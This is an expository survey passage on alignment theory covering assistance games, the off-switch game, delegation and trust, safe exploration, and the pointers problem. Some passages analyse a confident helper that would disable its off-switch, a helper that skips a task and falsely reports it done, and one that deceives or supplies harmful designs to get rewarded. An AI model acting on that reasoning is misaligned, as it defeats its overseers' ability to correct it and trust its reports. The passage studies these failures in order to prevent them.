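If reports were never off by more than 0.1, the helper's average true reward would fall short of a guaranteed payoff by at most 0.2. But Everitt and colleagues note that errors can be much larger, since the reported reward may be very high when the true reward is 0. They think it is more promising for an agent to learn the value of a situation without being in it, for instance from stories about what people value. The auction does not allow this, because the helper learns about an option only by taking it. If taking an option distorts the principal's report, the helper has no other evidence about that option.

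If the principal never reports anything, the helper cannot update any hypothesis's wealth, and the auction cannot run. Work on partial monitoring, which studies learners that may not see their own losses, helps to show when learning is still possible. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) divides a broad family of such problems into four classes by how fast worst-case regret must grow over n rounds. This regret is zero in trivial problems, grows roughly like √n in easy ones and n^(2/3) in hard ones, and is proportional to n in hopeless ones. Ignoring constant factors, the regret over a million rounds is 0, 1,000, 10,000 or 1,000,000, respectively.

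A problem is hopeless if the feedback cannot distinguish between actions that might each be the best. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) gives the example of guessing between two alternatives and receiving the same signal whether the guess is right or wrong. It also describes a spam filter that can accept a fixed loss to say "don't know" and receive useful feedback. Even if this loss is more than half the loss from a mistake, the problem is only hard. A helper could similarly accept the loss from occasionally consulting the principal, unless even the principal cannot tell whether its preferences have been satisfied.

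### When one test does lasting harm

Testing can be disastrous even if the principal reports every reward promptly and accurately. Suppose a hypothesis always recommends serving wild mushrooms and promises a reward of 1. The helper has to keep testing it as long as the helper's own estimates are lower. With an allowance of 1/t in round t, the hypothesis receives a total of about 14.4 in the first million rounds. If every test yields a reward of 0 and a winning bid is always at least 0.6, the helper serves the mushrooms at most 23 times in those rounds. This hardly affects the helper's average reward, but a single death cap could kill the principal.

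If all rewards were 0 from then on, the helper could still satisfy the criterion. Its estimates would fall to 0, and every hypothesis that promised more would build up a very poor record. The theorem about guaranteed payoffs would not help, because no option would guarantee a reward above 0.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result about agents that, in every computable environment, eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation they are in. If the true environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event, including its own destruction, or lose the ability to cause it. The agent has to keep trying everything, because one more attempt at something might bring maximal rewards forever. The theorem does not apply directly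 to bounded inductive agents, which aim only at the current reward, but their endless tests create a similar danger.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that guarantees about average performance assume that no single mistake does too much harm. An agent that runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds has only about a 37% chance of getting through them all safely. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim to maximize the product of the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. Their agent never observes its payoffs, but it can ask a mentor what to do.

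"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or face almost certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. However, the agent's additional risk compared with the mentor's and the rate at which it asks for help can both approach zero under two conditions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and the mentor's action in one situation must be almost as safe in similar ones.

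Cohen and colleagues also let a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. But Mentee needs credences over all computable environments, which an embedded agent cannot compute. Plaut and colleagues avoid this by having their agent judge how similar a new situation is to earlier ones.

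A principal could act as the mentor if its own choices are safe, but it might not spot every danger in the helper's plans. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid some dangerous courses of action only because these are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if someone else proposed them. It may therefore be safer for the helper to ask what the principal would do than whether the principal objects to a plan. The helper could then hold its auctions only among options that the principal would take itself. The theorems would still apply, since they hold for any series of decision problems, but the helper would never discover a better option that the principal would not have chosen.

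## Assistance games: treating the principal's utility as an unknown to be learned

A bounded inductive agent depends on accurate reports of its rewards, but the helper in an assistance game doesn't need to see any rewards. It treats the principal's utility function as an unknown fact and uses the principal's behaviour as evidence about it. The helper again maximizes expected utility, but it has to average over the utility functions the principal might have as well as over possible worlds.

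### The rules of the game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game formally. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals by watching the agent pursue them. This has two faults as a way of learning to help someone. First, a helper that adopted the goals it inferred would end up pursuing coffee for itself after watching someone make it. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the helper little, since they won't stop to show it where the spare beans are, for instance.

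An assistance game consists of:

- S, the states the world can be in, which both players observe
- A_H and A_R, the actions available to the principal and to the helper
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that state s′ follows state s after the two actions
- Θ, the possible values of a reward parameter θ, which only the principal observes
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
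- P₀, the probabilities of each starting state and value of θ, which both players know
- γ, a discount factor from 0 to 1 that can give later rewards less weight

In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a principal and a helper make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the principal and each staple 1 − θ, and the helper initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The principal first makes two items, and the helper then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a principal that ignored the helper would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The helper would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9.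 If the principal makes one of each instead, it loses 0.02, but the helper can learn that θ is near 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of policies, the principal teaches the helper in this way whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, even though the reward includes nothing for teaching.

Once the helper can learn nothing more about the principal's utility, it can act as if θ were equal to its average estimate, so its remaining uncertainty no longer affects what it should do.

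### From two players to one

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows how much harder planning becomes when agents with a common goal have different information. Its results apply when there are fewer rounds than states.

| Who is planning | Complexity class | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | polynomial |
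| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | exponential with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents that see different things | NEXP-complete | more than polynomial, and probably doubly exponential |

Doubly exponential time grows like 2^(2^n), which is about four billion for n = 5 and has over 300 digits for n = 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game can be solved more easily than the problems in the last row, even though its two players have different information, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. In each round, the coordinator chooses an action for the helper and a rule for the principal that assigns an action to every possible θ. The principal looks up the action for its own θ. The coordinator is a single agent that sees part of the state. Each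 state is a pair of a world state and a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| states. The helper can therefore behave optimally while remembering only the current world state and its credences about θ.

However, the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| choices in each round. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test this on a cooking game in which the principal wants one of several recipes. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, one for each ingredient and one for doing nothing. The coordinator then has 81 choices per round for three recipes and 2,187 for six. Since the principal knows θ, Malik and colleagues' algorithm can work out the principal's best reply to each of the helper's plans and ignore every other reply. The standard method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds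 for three, and ran out of memory with four. The new algorithm solved the game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds.

This still leaves the helper with a hard problem of the second kind in the table. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes exact solutions as intractable in general, except for a special class of games. The set Θ can also be enormous, like the set of possible worlds. And the coordinator has to program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible with real people.

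### A building game with 10^400 goals

A helper may be able to play well without solving the game exactly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a version of Minecraft. The principal wants to build a particular house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. The helper can't see the plan of the house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work on assistance games.

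AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the rewards and the principal's next actions, rather than enumerating these houses. It uses the predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. The search method comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the helper with a simulated principal that imitates human players, in 1,000 rounds of building houses the helper had not seen in training.

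| Helper | Share of house completed | Principal's building actions | Share of house built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO, a standard learning algorithm that does not plan ahead, struggled. Laidlaw and colleagues think this was because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions that real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When a player removed one block from a wall that AssistanceZero had built too high, AssistanceZero removed the rest of the extra blocks.

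These results show that a huge number of possible utility functions is not an obstacle in itself. But other features of the game make the helper's task easier. The houses come from a dataset of human designs, so the helper can learn in advance what people tend to build. The principal can see exactly what it wants, and anyone can undo a mistake by removing a block. The earlier plan with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster has none of these advantages.

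### When to let the principal decide

If a mistake would be hard to undo, the helper can ask first. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a simple version of this choice. The helper has a plan with utility U for the principal, but doesn't know what U is. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the principal either allows the plan or switches the helper off. The advantage of waiting over the helper's best alternative is

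Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average according to the helper's credences and π(U) is the probability that the principal allows a plan with utility U.

Suppose the helper has a credence of 0.7 that U is 10 and 0.3 that it is −10. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A perfect principal would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and Δ is 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect principal is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the helper thinks U could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free evidence, with the principal's decision as the evidence.

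If the principal instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the plan is worth, deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. If the principal decided by tossing a coin, the value of deferring would fall to 2.

The threshold of 0.3 equals the helper's chance of being wrong about the plan, and the same rule holds for other credences. If the helper has a credence p of at least 0.5 that the plan is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so the helper should defer only if the principal's error rate e is below 1 − p. At p = 0.95, the helper should defer only if the principal is wrong less than 5% of the time, and a helper that is certain should not defer to a principal that makes any mistakes.

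A helper that learns more about the principal's preferences therefore becomes less willing to let the principal stop it. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but the same thing happens if its confidence comes from a bad prior. A designer could make the helper less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this reduces the value the helper produces. They also note that in their game, the principal's decision is the helper's only source of further information. If there were other sources, the helper might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

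### Knowing how the principal goes wrong

The helper needs to know which kinds of mistakes the principal makes, as well as how often. If the principal misjudges 40% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, deferring is worth 3 and the helper should act alone. If the principal stops 40% of good plans but never allows a bad one, deferring is worth 4.2, so the helper should ask. If the principal allows 40% of bad plans but never stops a good one, deferring is worth 5.8.

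A common model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the principal allows a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. In the example above, the helper should defer if β = 10, which gives an error rate of about 27%, but act if β = 12, which gives a rate just over 30%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any credences and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the helper's choice depends on only five statistics, though the helper still has to know them.

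The helper also needs to know whether the principal is trying to teach it. In one of Malik and colleagues' cooking games, a principal that wants soup starts with the tomatoes, and one that wants a sandwich does nothing in the first round. Doing nothing signals a sandwich more clearly than adding bread or meat, which could go into either dish. This works if the helper expects a signal, but a real person may do nothing for another reason, such as answering the phone. In simulations with four recipes, the players prepared the right dish over 90% of the time when the principal was teaching, even if it made random errors. When the principal behaved as if it were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time, or 40% if it also made errors.

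The opposite assumption, that the principal is not trying to communicate, can leave it unable to correct the helper. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example where the principal wants one of two shapes made of blocks. For the first shape, the next block has to go beside the existing ones. For the second, it can go beside them or on top. If the helper has a credence b in the first shape and sees the principal put a block at the side, it should expect this with probability 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second. Its credence in the first shape rises to

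b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.2, it rises only to 1/3, so the helper builds the second shape. Putting the block on top would be stronger evidence for the second shape, so the principal has no way to get the first.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is for the helper to imagine a principal that anticipates this reasoning. Such a principal would put the block on top if it wanted the second shape, so the helper takes a block at the side to mean the first. They argue that this makes the helper easier to control even if its model of the principal is inaccurate, because the helper responds more strongly to what the principal does. They prove that this method is optimal only for games in which one action can reveal the goal.

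A helper could try to learn the principal's pattern of mistakes instead of assuming one. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) models the principal with two sets of hidden parameters, one for its rewards and one for its biases. But different combinations can produce the same behaviour. For example, a principal that always chooses the best option behaves like one with the opposite utilities that always chooses the worst. The helper can't tell these two apart however much it observes, so it has to rely on its prior.

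Even with the right model of the principal, the helper needs a kind of logical omniscience to learn from what it sees. Suppose the principal sacrifices its queen in a game of chess, and the helper doesn't know whether it is trying to win or to lose. If the principal is a strong player, the sacrifice suggests that it is trying to win if the move forces checkmate in twelve moves, and to lose otherwise. The helper has observed everything relevant, but can't tell which goal the sacrifice suggests until it has calculated whether the move forces checkmate. The standard solutions assume that the helper already knows how likely each action is for every value of θ.

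They also assume that the principal knows θ. In the two-plan example, the best plan depends on a program that nobody has finished running. If the principal doesn't know the output either, its behaviour can't reveal which plan is better.

### Playing the game with a toddler

*Robust Delegation*, the part of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* that contains the toddler example, presents that example as an assistance game. The game assumes that there is a θ to learn, that θ refers to things that exist, and that the principal's behaviour is evidence about θ. Any of these assumptions may be false for a toddler.

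Suppose a toddler always chooses whichever snack it heard last. The helper assumes that the toddler names its real favourite 80% of the time, and starts out thinking that the favourite is equally likely to be an apple or a biscuit. The helper asks "apple or biscuit?" ten times, and the toddler says "biscuit" every time. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the biscuit by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after ten answers the odds are 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. If the helper had asked "biscuit or apple?" each time, it would have become equally certain that the toddler prefers apples.

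The helper has followed the rules of probability correctly, but its model of how the toddler answers is wrong, so asking the same question again only makes it more confident in its mistake. A helper that understood the toddler better could avoid this error, but it could also word the question to get whichever answer it finds easiest to satisfy.

### Options the principal cannot compare

Adults can also give inconsistent answers without making a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers principals who can't rank all their options. Someone choosing between careers as a nurse and a carpenter may find neither better, without finding them equally good. A slightly higher salary for one would make it the better choice if the two were equally good, but it may not if the person can't compare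 them.

When such a principal has to choose anyway, it may say "nurse" on Monday and "carpenter" on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that it will then look irrational to the helper, which, by the result about deferring, can affect whether the helper defers. In the example with utilities of 10 and −10, a helper that took these reversals for random errors might set e at 0.5 and stop asking. It would then take over the decisions that the principal finds hardest and may most want to make itself. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the helper has to allow for incomplete preferences, so that "I can't compare these" is a possible answer.

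They also prove a version of the off-switch result in which the helper learns from preferences that the principal reports. If the principal's rationality is limited, the helper remains under the principal's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the principal's utilities, instead of relying on a single best estimate.

Benavoli and colleagues' last proposal is for a principal that wants the helper to stop when told to. If the penalty for disobeying is 1,000 units of utility, the helper will still disobey to carry out a plan that gains 1,001. To prevent this, they rank utilities in layers. The helper first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the value of the task only to break ties, so no gain in the lower layer can outweigh a loss in the upper one. These utilities are called non-Archimedean because they lack the Archimedean property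 of ordinary numbers, that enough small gains add up to more than any large one.

This solves the problem if the helper knows whether the principal has told it to stop. If the helper is unsure and averages within each layer, it should give up any amount of value in the task to reduce the chance of disobedience by even one in a billion. A helper that can never be certain what it heard might therefore do very little.

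### Trusting a helper whose choices are unpredictable

The principal wants help from an agent that can find better plans than it can, so it can't predict what the helper will do and may not recognise a good plan. In the example above, if the principal can only guess whether a plan is good, deferring to it is worth 2 and acting without asking is worth 4, so the helper should act. The principal therefore has to decide beforehand whether to trust the helper.

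Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of trust Vingean reflection. One agent relies on another, or on its future self, to pursue its goals intelligently, without knowing exactly what that agent will do. People do this when they plan a route through an unfamiliar city but not each step they will take. Standard decision theory has trouble describing this trust because it assumes that agents are logically omniscient. An omniscient principal that knew the helper would choose the best action would also know which action that was, so it would not need to trust the helper.

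*Robust Delegation* describes two ways in which formal models of such trust fail. A principal that trusts its own reasoning might therefore trust a helper that reasons the same way. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that all its own proofs lead to true conclusions can prove anything, including contradictions. Or the principal might trust the helper without requiring a reason. This tends to be consistent, but it allows each agent to leave a task to the next one forever, like the agent that never pushes Demski's button. Existing results that avoid both problems apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any outcome above a certain threshold.

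The principal could try to avoid the need for trust by writing instructions for every situation in advance. With three possible actions and 20 possible observations, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sets of instructions. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains why the problem is worse when the helper will also learn new logical facts. An omniscient principal can work out the best response to each observation and leave a simple list if the helper only makes observations, but if the helper will do calculations that the principal can't, the principal has to hand over control to a program it doesn't fully understand.

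Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should hand over its decisions. They first consider a helper that shares the principal's utilities but has different credences. The principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to this helper if and only if it totally trusts the helper, which means that

E_principal[X | E_helper(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

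for every quantity X and every number t. In words, if the principal learned that the helper expected X to be at least t, the principal would expect this too.

If the principal's and helper's utilities may also differ, the condition is stricter. Under some technical assumptions, Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal should delegate every decision only if learning the helper's credences and utilities would bring the principal to agree with the helper's preferences. Very few helpers could meet this condition. Delegating only a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify.

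For example, suppose the principal has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain and can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it does. The helper's credence in rain is 0.6 if it is going to rain and 0.4 if it isn't, so the helper is far too cautious. It would refuse a 90-cent ticket even when it was going to rain. Still, the principal never loses by delegating this bet, because the helper buys only winning tickets at prices between 40 and 60 cents and does what the principal would have done at other prices.

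A better-informed helper can still be a bad choice if its utilities differ enough from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues describe a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The principal would open it, for an average payoff of 2. The helper can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, but its own payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than the principal's, with equal probability. It therefore sometimes opens the box when this harms the principal, and sometimes leaves it closed when opening it would help. The principal's average payoff falls to about 1.92, so the principal should keep the decision. The case against delegating is stronger under Herrmann and colleagues' own scoring method, because it also penalises missed gains.

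The range of problems a helper can take on can matter more than its accuracy or its utilities. In another example, the helper has the same credences and utilities as the principal but can open five kinds of box instead of three, and the two additional kinds contain only gains. If the players are equally likely to meet each kind available to them, delegation raises the average payoff from about 0.67 to 1.9. The principal would benefit even if the helper kept 1 unit for itself each time.

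These comparisons assume that both agents are ideal Bayesians, an assumption Herrmann and colleagues defend as a benchmark. The comparisons also require the principal to estimate how often the helper will meet each kind of problem. This is hardest when the helper has a much greater reach than the principal, because it may meet problems the principal has never thought of.

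## Valuing things that exist only in the principal's world model

A principal can care about far more than it thinks about. Most people would like a stranger on another continent to be happy, but they make their decisions without finding out how happy that stranger is. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020) and a later commentary on it, Wentworth explains how an agent smaller than its world can have preferences about all of that world. His account also shows that a helper may struggle to act on those preferences because they concern things as the principal's world model represents them, and some of those things may not exist.

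### Expanding a model only where a question needs it

A computer can store an endless list of numbers as a short rule, called a generator, such as "start with 1 and keep doubling". It can then work out the tenth number, 512, only when a program needs it. Programmers call this lazy evaluation. Wentworth suggests that embedded agents model their world the same way. A short generator can describe a huge world, and the agent fills in details only where a question requires them.

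This would be of little use if the agent had to evaluate the whole world before making a choice, but it only has to compare its options. Suppose its utility is a sum of many terms,

U = f(X_1) + f(X_2) + … + f(X_n)

and its choice between actions a and b affects only X_3. The other terms are the same either way and cancel out:

EU(a) − EU(b) = E[f(X_3) | a] − E[f(X_3) | b]

Estimating only the terms an action affects can take far fewer samples than estimating the total. Suppose a million terms vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one action raises the average of a single term by 0.5. A helper that sampled whole worlds separately for each action would need about 32 million samples per action to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.25. If it sampled only the affected term, it would need 32 per action. This approach can also work when there are infinitely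 many terms and their sum may not converge, because an action that changes only three of them makes a finite expected difference if those three have finite expected values.

Lazy evaluation doesn't make a hard question easy. In the earlier chess example, the principal's wish concerns a single variable, but the helper still can't work out that variable's value.

### Effects that are small, widespread or entangled

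Wentworth argues that most actions have no significant, predictable effect on most of the world, because noise drowns out their influence. An agent can reasonably ignore an effect that is as likely to be good as bad, but small effects in a known direction can add up across many people. If a factory's smoke shortens ten million lives by an hour each, the total loss is more than 1,100 years of life. An agent that considers only the people its action noticeably affects will overlook this entire loss.

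The shortcut also requires the terms to be separate. If the principal wants wealth to be fairly equal, the value of giving somebody £100 depends on how much everyone else has, so the helper has to consider people its action doesn't affect.

In a comment on *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021), Wentworth says that people probably never evaluate their utility, and only compare actions that differ in fairly simple ways. A powerful helper may change so much at once that few terms cancel in the comparison. For example, someone can choose between two kitchen taps but not between two designs for a country's water supply. This is one reason to define preferences by an idealised judgement.

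The principal's shortcuts also hide its preferences from the helper. As Wentworth points out, behaviour reveals nothing about how much someone values the happiness of people they can't affect. A principal that cares about such people may act exactly like one that doesn't, so the helper in an assistance game could watch its principal forever without learning which kind it has. This matters once the helper can affect those people itself.

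### The pointers problem

Most of what people care about is latent variables, which are quantities in a world model that an agent infers but never directly observes. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are latent variables, since the eyes receive only light. Even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

People also care about the actual values of these variables, not only their own estimates. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque that will leave the solar system on a spacecraft. We would be unhappy if the engraver left our names off, but we might never find out. Suppose the engraving costs 1 and is worth 10 to us. A helper that maximizes our reported satisfaction could skip the engraving and tell us it was done. We would report the same satisfaction, and the helper would save the 1.

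Expected utility theory can handle the plaque, because it doesn't require an agent to learn its utility afterwards. But it is difficult to teach the helper what to maximize. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of the worlds, a mass killing is taking place in a remote country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the killing. The system may conclude that the person prefers killings to go unreported.

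The system could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions. That would work only if the person could predict what each action would do and each action made sense in the person's world model. Somebody who lived before modern biology, for example, could not have assessed a plan that involved genetic engineering.

Sometimes the thing the principal cares about doesn't exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. In the earlier case of the hammer and the concrete wall, the principal was wrong about how to hang a picture, but the helper could still tell whether the picture was hanging. Here the principal is wrong about whether ghosts exist, and the helper's model contains no ghosts whose happiness it could check.

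Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because an agent's latent variables seem to that agent to point to real things. The problem is to define what it means for variables in the world, or in another agent's model, to correspond to the latent variables in the principal's model, and to find the ones that do. A helper that uses the principal's model may make wrong predictions, but if it uses its own, better model, the principal's utility may be undefined.

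### Ontological crises

The same problem can arise for a single agent that changes its mind about what the world contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. An agent like AIXI avoids this problem because its goal concerns only its perceptions, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

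De Blanc instead translates the goal. He looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, and gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. If the map is probabilistic, the new state gets the average utility of its possible matches. A good map should let either model be used in place of the other. For example, one could predict what an action will do in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back. His algorithm searches for maps in both directions that make such predictions, and predictions of what the agent will observe, as accurate as possible.

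He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The matches and the first column of utilities below come from the best of ten runs. The last column shows the utilities that the same map gives for a different goal.

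| New position | Matching old position | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

As expected, an agent that wanted to stand at the right end still wants to, but one that wanted to stand in the second position now half-wants to stand in the middle. The second preference follows from the map, but it is hard to say whether the agent ought to have it.

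De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires both models to have the same actions and observations, which may suit an agent that revises its own theory but not a principal and a helper with different senses. The algorithm returns the best available map even when every map is bad, so it would still match ghosts to something.

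Wentworth thinks a general translation method is probably possible if it can return an error when nothing corresponds to the thing being translated. Kosoy has proposed a formal model of the problem. In it, one incomplete model of the world defines the utility, and every hypothesis about the world is a refinement of that model.

### Using the principal's prior as well as its utility

Demski doubts that translation is what the principal should want. In the original formula for helping, the helper combines its own credences with the principal's utilities. Demski argues that it should use the principal's prior too:

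EU(a) = Σ_w P_principal(w | a, e) × U_principal(w)

Here e is the helper's evidence, so P_principal(w | a, e) is the credence the principal's prior would give to world w after updating on that evidence. The helper doesn't simply adopt the principal's current beliefs.

He argues from the principal's point of view. If the helper believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the principal doesn't trust this belief, the helper may make plans that the principal has good reason to reject, even if it knows the principal's utilities perfectly. If the principal would trust the helper's model after seeing the evidence for it, a helper that uses the principal's prior will trust the model too, so it loses nothing by using that prior.

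For example, suppose the principal starts with 1% credence that the helper's forecasting method is right 95% of the time and 99% credence that it is right half the time. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds in favour of 95% accuracy by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After ten correct forecasts in a row, the principal's credence in 95% accuracy is about 86%, and after twenty it is above 99.9%.

Using the prior and the utilities together also removes a difficulty that arises in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory. In the earlier example of two principals with identical preferences, one valued A, B and C at 10, 0 and −4, and the other at 6⅔, 0 and −5. By their own credences, both were indifferent between B and "A or C". A helper that takes both its credences and its values from either principal will have the same preferences as they do. But suppose the helper uses its own credences and thinks C is twice as likely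 as A. With the first principal's values, "A or C" is worth (10 − 8)/3, or about 0.67, so the helper prefers it to B. With the second principal's values, it is worth (6⅔ − 10)/3, or about −1.1, so the helper prefers B. The helper's choice then depends on a difference between the principals that can't be inferred from their preferences.

Many readers disliked the idea of an AI system that reasons from human priors, because human beliefs are often badly wrong. Demski replies that he means the prior people would endorse on reflection, not one extracted from their behaviour or their brains. This makes the proposal more attractive but harder to carry out, because nobody has written such a prior down. In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy asks how a helper could do better than a principal that already acts well by the same prior. She answers that the helper may have observations, actions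 and computing power that the principal lacks.

The proposal handles some versions of the ghost example easily. If a principal's prior and utilities cover worlds without ghosts, the helper can use them once the evidence shows that there are no ghosts. A principal who only wanted any existing ghosts to be happy would then have no unmet wishes about ghosts.

Demski makes the example harder by imagining someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, which is their reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. If this person learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep their values and drop the explanation, keep only the pleasures that never depended on ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have had anyway. Their psychology may determine how they would react. But if they don't trust that reaction in advance, they need help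 thinking the question through, and the helper shouldn't treat the reaction as their real preference.

### Depression, and a helper that tracks the truth

A latent variable can also be a convenient simplification. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Demski imagines a principal who wants to eliminate depression but can't grasp how all the symptoms interact, and a helper whose model includes those interactions. The helper ought to be better at treating depression because it understands more, but its model has no "depression" variable for it to reduce.

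A helper asked to cure depression could aim to convince the principal that depression has been cured, which would be a disaster, or it could use the principal's cruder model and treat patients badly. Demski proposes avoiding both by testing whether the principal believes that the helper's estimate of depression tracks the true amount. The helper must not aim to match the principal's own estimate, because it could do that by deception.

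The principal can meet this condition without understanding the helper's model. Demski describes a psychiatrist who has a doctorate in research psychology, a good grasp of philosophy, and a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust her judgement of how depressed somebody is more than their own judgement. The condition resembles Herrmann and colleagues' total trust, but it applies even if the quantity exists only in the principal's model.

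Since the test depends on what the principal believes, it can go wrong when the principal trusts the wrong expert. A principal who is sure that a certain medium can talk to ghosts might want the helper to follow the medium's advice. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective, because if a variable may not objectively exist, only the principal can say what would count as a more accurate estimate of it. He also does not rule out that the helper could drop the variable altogether if the principal expects the helper's policy to do good without it.

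### Finding a concept and caring about it

In a discussion of Wentworth's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a highly capable AI system would understand what people mean by ordinary words, so people could identify the right variables in its model by describing them in English. Making the system care about those variables would remain a separate "motivation problem". He compared this to talking with an alien until both sides have the same concept of human happiness, when the alien may still not care whether anyone is happy.

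Wentworth replied that even if the right variables exist somewhere in the system, people need to know which ones they are so that they can train the system on only those. Suppose a system wants a certain button pushed, and someone offers to push it in return for a fusion generator design. The system may understand exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that nobody will notice until after the button is pushed.

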